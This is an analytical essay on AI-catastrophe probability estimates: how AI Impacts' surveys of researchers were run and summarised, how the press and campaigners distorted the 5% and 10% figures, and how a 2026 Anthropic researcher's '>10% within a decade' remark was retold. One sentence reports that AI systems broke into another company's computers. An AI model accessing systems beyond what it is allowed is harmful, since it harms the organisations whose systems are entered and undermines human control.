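Teigen advises communicators to phrase a forecast in more than one way, for example "it is likely, but far from certain". A forecast about AI might be "a ten percent chance that it kills everyone, and a ninety percent chance that it doesn't". This wording gives both outcomes equal space, but anyone who quotes it can leave out the second half.

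## The surveys of AI researchers behind the 5 and 10 percent figures

The "5 percent" and "10 percent" that people often attribute to AI researchers come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, published in November, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a more recent survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That result shows what researchers want done but doesn't give a probability of catastrophe.

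AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* about its methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon", so the 2023 survey seems to be the latest with published figures. Its respondents answered three years ago, before most of the progress that worries researchers in 2026.

### Who took part

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts listed everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It randomly split the list with another research team and contacted about 4,271 people from its half. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 replied, a response rate of 17%.

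The 2023 survey went to researchers who had published in any of six conferences and journals. AI Impacts found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. It offered each person $50 for a survey that typically took 16 minutes, because a trial had shown that payment brought in more replies. The results first appeared in January 2024. The peer-reviewed version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025 and covers both surveys.

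To fit in more questions without making the survey longer, AI Impacts asked most questions of only a random subset of respondents. In 2023 everyone received a general question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, plus one of three versions of a question about human extinction or something similarly bad. About half received the first version, and about a quarter received each of the others.

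### The questions and the answers

Respondents to the general question were asked to assume that there will at some point be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then estimated its overall impact "on humanity, in the long run" by dividing 100% probability among five outcomes. The best was "extremely good", with rapidly growing human flourishing as its example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as its example.

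The first of the three extinction questions asked how probable it was that "future AI advances" would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, new in 2023, repeated the first and added "within the next 100 years".

The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues, the 2022 write-up, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). A dash means these sources give no exact figure.

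| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: "extremely bad" outcome | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| General: "extremely bad" outcome | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction: "future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| Extinction: "future AI advances" | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction: "human inability to control" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | – |
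| Extinction: "human inability to control" | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction: "future AI advances", within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In both years, the median answer was 10% for the question about "human inability to control" AI and 5% for every other version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, for example, compares the Harvard audience's answers with the 5% median from the 1,321 people who received the first version in 2023.

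The control question should logically get the lower answers, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which "future AI advances" could cause extinction. People could also cause it with AI they fully control, for example by using it to help build a weapon. AI Impacts offers two explanations for the higher answers to the control question. The difference may be noise, since different people answered the two questions. Or it may be due to the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more probable when its description matches a familiar picture. Many people imagine an AI escaping human control when they think of an AI catastrophe, so naming that scenario may have made the danger seem more likely. The same difference appeared in 2023 with four times as many answers, which counts somewhat against noise.

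### A median of 5% and a mean of 16%

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the mean is their total divided by the number of people. Suppose eleven researchers gave these invented answers to an extinction question, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, **5**, 10, 10, 20, 50, 75

The sixth answer is 5, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 178, so the mean is 178 / 11, or 16.2%, the same as the real mean for the first version of the question in 2023. Most of the total comes from the two people who said 50 and 75. Without them the mean would be 53 / 9, or about 6%, and the median would still be 5%.

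Both figures are valid summaries of the same answers. The median is the middle researcher's estimate, and a few extreme answers hardly affect it. The mean gives every researcher's estimate equal weight, which makes it the natural choice for combining the estimates into one probability for calculating expected losses. The mean is about three times as high as the median.

"Half of researchers gave at least 5%" and "half of researchers gave 5% or less" both correctly describe a median of 5%, but the second sounds much more reassuring. "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance" is a different claim, because it suggests they broadly agree. In the invented example, only two of the eleven people said 5%, while four gave lower answers and five said 10% or more.

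On the general question in 2022, 25% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, 48% put it at 10% or more, and about a quarter were in between. Saying that the typical researcher believed the chance was about 5% would be a poor summary of these answers.

### How far the answers cluster on round figures

The published results also show that hardly anyone chose a figure between 5 and 10. For the first version of the extinction question in 2023, the median was 5%, so at least half of the answers were 5% or lower. Another 47% were 10% or higher, which leaves at most about 3% in between. For the general question in 2022, the same calculation leaves at most about 2%. We can't tell from these figures how many people wrote exactly 5 or 10, but the gap is hard to explain unless answers clustered strongly at round numbers.

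(The calculation depends on the 47% including people who answered exactly 10%. The text of Grace and colleagues describes these shares as people who gave more than 10%, while a chart in the same paper has "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because 51% of people could not have answered above 10% on a question whose median was 10%.)

Heaping makes the median a crude measure. If almost nobody answers between 5% and 10%, the median tends to stay at 5% until about half of the respondents answer 10% or more, and then it jumps to 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more to the question about "future AI advances", and 51% did to the one about "human inability to control". The second question's median was therefore twice as large, but with samples of this size, a four-point difference could easily be chance. If about 30 of the 661 people who received the control question had answered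 5% instead of 10% or more, its median would probably have been 5% as well.

The median can also stay the same while opinion changes. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the mean rose from 9% to 14% and then fell back to 9%. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. If that share had been slightly above half in 2022, AI Impacts would probably have reported that the median risk doubled that year and halved the next.

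Some of this heaping may come from the questions, since it is easier to divide 100% among five outcomes in fives and tens. People who have a real estimate also round it. Most forecasters did so in the tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied, and their rounded figures still carried information. So the clustering doesn't show that respondents were only using a number to express concern, though a researcher whose estimate was 7% probably appears in the results as a 5 or a 10.

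### Too few answers

The common criticism that only a handful of people answered the best-known questions is mostly a misunderstanding in the case of the 2023 survey. Only about a quarter of the respondents, 655 people, answered the question about the next 100 years, but the survey chose them at random, and nearly all the others answered one of the other two versions. AI Impacts also reports that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and that 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey.

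The criticism is stronger for 2022, when the 10% median came from 162 people. A random sample of that size can estimate the share of researchers who would say 10% or more only to within about eight percentage points either way. Because answers cluster at round numbers, that margin is enough to move the median from 10% to 5%. Dropout was also higher than in 2023, with only 73% of those who started the 2022 survey finishing it. The 2023 result is better evidence for the 10% figure, though only for the control question.

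### Who chose to reply

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, and those who did may have been unusually worried about AI. To reduce this risk, AI Impacts described the subject vaguely in its invitation, as "the future of AI progress", offered payment, and sent at least four reminders. It also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely than average to reply, but seniority made little difference to people's answers.

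Some respondents said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, for example because the subject had only come up in conversation a few times. Their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%, which is AI Impacts' best reply to the claim that activists within the field produced the overall median. Only about 10% of all respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs.

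This reply is less effective against the opposite possibility, that researchers who found the subject silly skipped the survey. Someone can dismiss the risk without having thought about it much, and even the respondents who had given it little thought had chosen to take a survey about the future of AI. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Only 12 did, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. Twelve people are far too few to show how common this motive is.

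The median could have been lower if the researchers who didn't reply were somewhat more skeptical than those who did. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of the people who didn't reply would have done the same, the share among everyone contacted would be 0.15 × 58 + 0.85 × 48 = 49.5%, and the median would fall below 5%. An earlier survey, which Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019, did find a lower median. They contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and the 524 who took part gave an extremely bad outcome a median chance of 2%, although that question was worded slightly differently.

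It is safer to conclude that about half of AI researchers see a risk of at least several percent than to rely on any exact median. If only 48% of all AI researchers gave a catastrophe at least a 5% chance, the median would be below 5%, but the worry would still be widespread in the field.

### Wording that suggests catastrophe

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, and he says many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. His refusal also means that the results omit one skeptic's opinion.

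AI Impacts replies that it asked about the danger in several ways to test whether wording affected the answers, and that the medians were all 5% or 10%. It adds that the survey also covered harms such as misinformation and inequality. Half of the respondents rated their concern about these before they saw any mention of extinction.

The similar medians show that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. Adding "within the next 100 years", for instance, left the median at 5%. But all four questions mention human extinction, so comparing them can't show whether the mention itself raises people's answers. Testing that would require asking some respondents a question that doesn't mention extinction, such as an open request to list the most important effects of AI and say how likely each is.

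In a 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in language technology whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 people who took part, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. These results could be consistent with those of AI Impacts, though they look more skeptical. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might well decline to call it plausible, since people disagree about the meaning of that word as much as they do about "possible".

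The means also differ greatly, which the medians don't show. In 2023 nearly everyone answered both the general question and one of the three extinction questions. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% on the general question, and the mean across the extinction questions was about 16.6%. If anything, the general question should have had the higher mean, because "extremely bad" can include disasters short of extinction or disempowerment, and respondents were told for that question to assume that very powerful AI would exist.

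The form of the answer probably explains part of this. Someone dividing 100% among five outcomes has to leave room for the other four when choosing a figure for one, whereas someone filling in a single blank can write anything from 0 to 100. Some may have written "50" to mean they had no idea, as in the surveys that Fischhoff and De Bruin examined, which would raise the mean much more than the median. AI Impacts is right that the medians change little across different wordings, but this is partly because medians are insensitive to the kind of answer that changed.

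Other parts of the survey show that small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such effects suggest even the combined answers are not an accurate guide to what will happen. They point out that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and AI Impacts advises treating the answers as rough estimates.

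### What people meant by their answers

Some critics suspect that people who write "5%" mean something far smaller, such as one in a million, and pick a low whole number because the question asks for a percentage. In a study that Ezra Karger and colleagues published in 2023, members of the public gave vastly lower estimates of the risk from AI after seeing the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would naturally write 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would write 5. It adds that many people answered 10% or more, and that those answers can't all be attempts to express a tiny number. This seems convincing for the median, though people who wrote 1% could still have meant almost any smaller number.

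It is less clear which disaster the respondents had in mind. AI Impacts included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in the question to cover futures in which people survive but humanity has effectively lost everything. So nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% was for literal extinction. AI Impacts thinks the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other dangers when allowed to, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. It warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead people.

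## How the press and campaigners retold the survey figures

Far more people have probably come across these figures in talks and news stories than in AI Impacts' own reports. Retellings usually have to be much shorter than the original. Some writers shortened the result without changing its meaning, but others changed who had given the figure or which outcome it referred to.

### "Half of AI researchers"

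The best-known retelling comes from the 2022 survey. AI Impacts reported a median of 10% for the question about "human inability to control" AI causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for the site Warp News, Sundin counted 81 of the 162 answers at 10% or more, so it was accurate to say that half of the people who answered this question gave at least a 10% chance.

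According to Sundin, a looser version had been spreading since late 2022 but gained momentum from "The AI Dilemma", a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. The two founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the harms of technology. They gave the talk to heads of institutions and media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. In a transcript, Harris calls the figure "a stat that took me by surprise" and says it twice. He compares it to boarding a plane when half of its engineers see a 10% chance that everybody goes down.

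On 24 March 2023, Harris and Raskin published the figure in two forms. The page for a podcast of the talk, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), listed it first among the "major takeaways". *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), a New York Times essay they wrote with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, opened with the plane analogy. They also appeared on NBC, where the anchor Lester Holt gave his own version, transcribed in the forum post *Video Link*. A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark used the figure in a Time magazine article, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), which compared AI to an approaching asteroid.

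| Version | Who gave at least 10% | The outcome | The cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Half of the 162 people who answered | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Inability to control AI |
| Center for Humane Technology | "Half of AI researchers" | Extinction | Inability to control AI |
| Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Future AI systems |
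| Holt on NBC | "Nearly half" in a survey of AI researchers | An "extremely bad outcome like human extinction" | AI |
| Tegmark | "Half of all AI researchers" | Extinction | AI |

The podcast page omitted disempowerment, the essay omitted the loss of control, and Tegmark omitted both. He first wrote "half of AI researchers" and later in the article added the word "all".

Leaving out the loss of control matters because the broader question about "future AI advances" had a median of only 5%. Harari and colleagues and Tegmark thus attached the higher figure to a description much closer to the question that had produced the lower one. They could reply that the broader risk includes the narrower one and so must be at least as likely, but the respondents' median for the broader risk was lower.

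The essay also made the evidence look larger. Its figure of "over 700" fits the survey as a whole, which had 738 respondents, but is more than four times the number who answered this question. Harari and colleagues described these people as the researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but AI Impacts had contacted people who published at two academic conferences, wherever they worked.

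Holt's version is the best supported of the four retellings because it matches the survey's general question, on which 48% of 559 people gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. When Holt asked Raskin for his own view of the risk, Raskin answered "I don't know!" and went back to the plane comparison. He seems to have been using the researchers' figure as a threshold claim, to show that the danger was too large to ignore, without holding any estimate himself.

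Other outlets repeated the sentence, with Stuff (2023) in South Africa quoting the essay's version and Futurism quoting Tegmark's. BroBible left the 10% out of its headline, writing that half of artificial intelligence researchers "Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct". Taken literally, half is too low, because only a quarter of respondents had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, so about three quarters thought AI could cause one. But many readers will have taken the headline to mean that half of researchers expect extinction.

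### Corrections with errors of their own

In a fact-check, Sundin rightly objected to the essay's figure of "over 700" and pointed out that the broader question had a median of 5%. Sundin also complained that campaigners quoted only the bad outcomes. On the general question, 110 people gave at least a 50% chance to an extremely good outcome, and 50 gave at least that much to an extremely bad one. Sundin jokingly suggested the headline "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!"

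His main argument, though, was that the control question had a 4% response rate, which he got by dividing 162 by the 4,271 people contacted. That counts people randomly given other questions as if they had declined to answer this one.

The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* made the same mistake and gave 3%. That figure fits the 149 people who answered the question about "future AI advances", so the article seems to have taken its count from the wrong question. It also describes an interview in which the journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris for relying on a single question with around 150 responses. Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey." According to the article, he co-wrote the Times essay around that survey weeks later.

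Swisher's objection was good at the time because so few people had answered. Sundin had written that the claim by Harris and the others "isn't true". Their claim did overstate what the 2022 survey could show, but the much larger 2023 survey produced nearly the same result among the people who replied.

### "A 5% chance" in January 2024

When the results of the 2023 survey came out, journalists mostly reported the 5% median. Scientific American described the headlines as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance AI could wipe out humanity. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* was typical, and Semafor wrote in the first sentence that "a majority" thought so.

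On the general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%, so only 20% gave a figure from 5% up to just under 10%. Semafor had left out "at least", so the headline presented the view of about one researcher in five as that of researchers in general. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* attributed the 5 percent chance to "over 1,500" researchers. That is about 58% of the 2,704 people who answered, so this count must also include everyone who said 10, 20 or 50 percent.

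The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* attributed the 48% figure to participants as a whole. In the paper by Grace and colleagues, 48% is the share of "net optimists" who gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. Net optimists were the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The article also replaced the 5% with the phrase "a small chance". British readers in an experiment by Juanchich and colleagues took the similar phrase "a small probability" to mean 15% on average, so some of The Independent's readers may have understood the chance to be three times as high as the survey's figure.

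Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* understated the result in three places. It gave 5% as the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the median for losing control was 10%. It reported that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, when those optimists had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. A caption said that "some researchers" gave an answer of at least 10% to the question about losing control, but 51% of those asked had done so.

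A few writers mistook the median probability of 5% for a share of researchers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* had warned in March 2023 that the median does not mean that about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome, which would be "much less alarming". Ten months later, the news site Decrypt reported the new median as about 5% of researchers seeing a high chance of disaster. Astral Codex Ten follows the field closely, but its *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* made the same mistake, describing the 2016 survey as one of experts "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome".

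The true shares happen to be fairly close to 5%. AI Impacts found that 3% of respondents in 2016 and 9% in 2022 thought an extremely bad outcome was at least as likely as not. The retelling is still badly misleading because it lets readers assume that the other 95% aren't worried.

Other writers confused the median with the mean. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, quoted the question's full wording, including disempowerment, but called the median of 5 percent "the mean prediction". The mean was 16.2 percent. IT Brew (2024) wrote of "an average estimate of 5%", which is harder to fault because people use "average" for both, but most readers would still assume it was the mean. JLW Newsletter (2026) avoided the confusion in a few words by printing the median and the mean side by side.

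### Which changes raise the alarm

The examples below are grouped by the kind of change. They aren't a random sample of the coverage, so they can't show how common each kind is.

| Change | Example | Effect on the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents become all researchers | Tegmark's "half of all AI researchers" | Raises it if worried people were likelier to reply |
| Extinction or disempowerment becomes extinction | Center for Humane Technology's "humans will go extinct" | Raises it |
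| A credence becomes a finding | "AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction" | Raises it, with the number unchanged |
| A median becomes a consensus | Semafor's "Researchers think there's a 5% chance" | Hides both the most and the least worried |
| A share of people replaces a probability | Astral Codex Ten's "5% of whom predicted" | Lowers it |
| A median becomes a mean | Felton's "mean prediction" | Lowers it |
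| "At least 5%" becomes something weaker | Gizmodo's "non-zero" | Lowers it |

The campaigners' changes mostly made the result more frightening. Journalists made it milder in several cases and more frightening in others, so haste seems a likelier cause of their changes than a wish to scare people.

The change from a credence to a finding is easy to miss because every number in the sentence can be right. FOX 9's headline *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024), which continued "survey of scientists says", presents the 5% as something scientists had discovered about AI. But a survey can measure how many people hold a belief without measuring whether it is correct.

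The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called the plane comparison "wildly misleading" in a thread about the Times essay, arguing that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, while the estimates of an AI apocalypse are "just made-up numbers". Sundin similarly said that asking today's researchers about superintelligence is like asking the Wright brothers in 1903 how safe a jumbo jet would be. Tegmark's asteroid comparison has the same weakness, since astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact from measurements of an asteroid's path.

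The comparison also adds a time limit. A passenger faces the danger within hours, but the 2022 question set no limit, so a respondent's 10% could have referred to the risk over centuries.

Harris and Raskin compared AI to a plane and asked whether anyone should board. If half of the plane's engineers thought it had a 10% chance of crashing, most passengers would rightly stay off without asking for the calculations. The comparison works as an argument that a risk can be worth acting on before anyone has measured it, but it misleads people who conclude that the risk from AI has been measured. It has stayed in use, and Axios used a version with Boeing's head of safety in September 2026.

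### When a shorter version is good enough

Some short accounts of the surveys keep the main point. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told New Scientist, in remarks that OODA Loop reproduced, that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is much more informative than the exact percentage. When IT Brew asked her whether 5% was good or bad news, she called it "totally bad news". In her view, readers who remember only that many AI researchers take the danger seriously have learned the most important thing.

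AI Impacts gives a reason for this in its FAQ. Even rough guesses are enough to show that some people who work in AI worry about it destroying humanity. People have often assumed or said that nobody does, which could reassure the public if it were true. The FAQ adds that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding.

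Shortening "half of those who answered" to "half of AI researchers" is forgivable. Newspapers do something similar when they report a poll of a thousand adults as what "Americans" think, though pollsters usually adjust their samples to match the population, and most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted never replied. Leaving out disempowerment is harder to judge. AI Impacts considers the distinction between extinction and disempowerment unimportant for many purposes, but it also notes that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind. A reader who wants to know whether researchers expect everyone to die needs to know that the figure also covers disempowerment.

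The defence doesn't apply to the other changes. A reader told that 5% of researchers predict disaster would wrongly conclude that worry is rare in the field, which is the assumption Grace wanted the surveys to correct. "There is a 5% chance" conveys the level of concern roughly correctly but encourages people to treat the number as a measurement, for example by comparing it with the risk of a plane crash. The consensus version hides the disagreement, which is one of the best reasons to doubt that anyone knows the answer.

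Scientific American described the outcome in full, then reported in one short sentence that half of respondents "predicted a probability of 5 percent or more". The survey's year, response rate, estimate and outcome can all fit in a single sentence of fewer than 40 words: "In a 2023 survey that 15% of invited AI researchers answered, at least half of respondents estimated a 5% or greater chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment."

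## One researcher's "more than 10%" in September 2026 and how it was read

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. In a thread of seven posts, he accused both companies of racing toward AI that can improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but he gave no figure for how likely this was.

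Less than an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

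Hubinger also wrote that the risk from existing models was "low", according to the news site GDN Online. He worried that the technology might soon improve itself enough to threaten humanity, though he didn't explain how it could wipe people out.

Coxon's announcement soon had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Employees of AI companies had issued similar warnings before. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023, and cited Hubinger's public support as one difference in this case. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the public was also more ready to listen. AI systems had broken into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, that summer, and had produced striking results in mathematics.

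### What Hubinger claimed

Hubinger made two claims about extinction. The first, "AI could kill all humans", is about what is possible. He made it on behalf of a group ("we") and gave no figure or deadline. "Could" fits any degree of risk, as Teigen found with "can", so one colleague who puts the chance at 1% and another who puts it at 60% could both agree with the sentence. The second claim is Hubinger's alone ("I personally think") and has both a figure and a deadline. "It" presumably refers to the chance that AI will kill all humans, though he didn't say so explicitly.

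Hubinger's figure is more specific than most catastrophe percentages. Lambert considers it "useless" to estimate the chance of annihilation, but credits Hubinger with at least being clear about the event, since people often use "existential risk" to mean very different things. The figure is also unconditional. It already allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in the next ten years, so Hubinger's figure assuming someone does would be at least as high.

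He didn't say how far above 10% his estimate is. "More than" is typical of a threshold claim, whereas "I personally think" and the ten-year limit are more typical of an estimate. He also gave no reasons for choosing 10% over 5% or 20%, so readers had little besides his job to help them judge the number.

Hubinger's statement about the lack of a plan may be more informative than the figure. It concerns research at his own company, which he is in an excellent position to know about, and his colleagues could contradict him if he were wrong. It also lost some of its qualifications as people repeated it. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quoted him correctly but then wrote that Anthropic "is not on a path to finding" a plan. Hubinger's phrase, "not clearly on track", allows that the company might be on track.

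### How the claim changed in the news

Some reporters repeated the claim accurately. Fortune's account kept "personally", "greater than 10%" and the ten-year limit, and so did the quotation in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. But Nolan then called the figure close to the 10% median from AI Impacts' 2022 survey question about losing control of AI. Although the numbers are close, the claims are very different, because the survey question had no deadline and also counted disempowerment.

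Headline writers often joined the figure to the word "could", as in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The BBC did the same in a passage that appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), though it clearly attributed the belief to Hubinger. The quoted words are his, but they come from the sentence in which he gave no number.

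Taken literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it *will*. If AI had a 10% chance of gaining the power to kill everyone and, if it did, a 50% chance of using it, the chance of extinction would be 5%. Most readers probably took the claim to mean "will", but anyone who wanted to play down the warning could fairly point out that many things could happen.

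Others dropped "more than". Maxwell (2026) is headlined *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, which turns a minimum into a single estimate. On the PBS NewsHour, in a transcript published by OPB, the anchor Geoff Bennett spoke of a "roughly 10 percent chance". "Roughly" allows for 8%, which Hubinger had ruled out. Bennett also said "he" right after a discussion of Coxon, so viewers may have thought the figure was Coxon's.

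Maxwell's opening sentence puts the chance at 10% "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger hadn't stated. This makes the risk sound lower. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people develop safeguards that remove the danger completely. A 10% risk without safeguards would then be 5% overall, and Hubinger's "more than 10%" overall would mean more than 20% without safeguards.

Scribner gave the mildest version, writing that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That phrase also covers a chance of one in a billion, so a reader who saw only Scribner's sentence would learn that the researchers hadn't ruled out extinction, and could easily conclude that they were being pedantic.

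"Acknowledged" has the opposite effect, because people acknowledge facts. Fox Business went further in its page title for *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), in which a senior Anthropic official "admits" that the risk "is greater than 10 percent". Hubinger had reported a belief, and "admits" presents it as something Anthropic knew and had been hiding. Yet Scribner explains that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, so there was no such fact to acknowledge.

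Small changes in wording could also change the event being described. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* gave the figure in its first sentence as the chance of "AI killing humans", without "all". A single fatal accident would fit that description. PBS similarly softened Coxon's words, reporting that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade.

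### By 2030, within ten years or by 2100

Some coverage also changed the deadline. Amanda Shendruk, who writes the data newsletter Not-Ship, opened *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) by quoting Hubinger's post word for word, then a few lines later described it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". An Irish Times headline about a "10% chance" uses the same year but doesn't name Hubinger. The summary under it puts the odds of humans still existing by then at "almost 90 per cent".

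The year 2030 probably comes from Coxon, who had written "by the end of the decade". Several reports conflated the two men's deadlines. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) began by saying that researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Coxon's deadline and then wrote that Hubinger worried about "this scenario", which made his "it" seem to refer to extinction by 2030. A headline in Gigazine, a Japanese news site, wrongly put the deadline later, at the end of the century, which may be a mistranslation of Coxon's phrase.

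The three deadlines are easier to compare as yearly risks. If the risk r is the same every year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives r = 1 − 0.9^(1/n).

| Deadline for a 10% risk | Years from 2026 | Constant yearly risk | Chance within ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | about 4 | 2.6%, or 1 in 38 | 23% |
| Within the next decade | 10 | 1.05%, or 1 in 95 | 10% |
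| By the end of the century | about 74 | 0.14%, or 1 in 700 | 1.4% |

The yearly risk in the first row is about 18 times that in the last, although the headline figure is 10% in both. Someone who believed the first version might reasonably wonder whether to bother with a pension, which is the question in the Irish Times headline. For someone who believed the last, the yearly risk would be similar to that of many dangers people live with, though few of those would kill everyone at once.

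Hubinger probably had a rising risk in mind rather than a constant one. He considers today's models low-risk and worries about what they might become, so his yearly risk presumably starts below 1%. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over ten years gives a 4% chance of extinction in the first four years. With a rising rate, that chance would be lower, and "10% by 2030" would exaggerate his claim by more than the table suggests.

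### A gaffe, an advertisement or a threat

People also disagreed about why Hubinger posted the figure. Axios reported that many saw the post, which came weeks before Anthropic was due to go public, as either a nightmarish communications blunder or a calculated attempt to sell fear. Critics of the AI companies argue that such warnings raise the companies' value by making their products sound powerful, and invite regulation that would protect the largest firms from competitors.

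Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He later told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is a good answer for Coxon but doesn't cover Hubinger, who still worked there. The better evidence for Hubinger is the rest of his post, because a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to announce that it had no plan for controlling its future products.

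Lambert, who disagrees with both men about the risk, thinks Coxon acted in good faith. He also notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal beforehand, and suspects he asked advocacy groups to spread the word. A warning can be sincere even if its publicity was planned. But even if everyone involved was sincere, that would show only that Hubinger really believed the 10% figure, not that it was correct.

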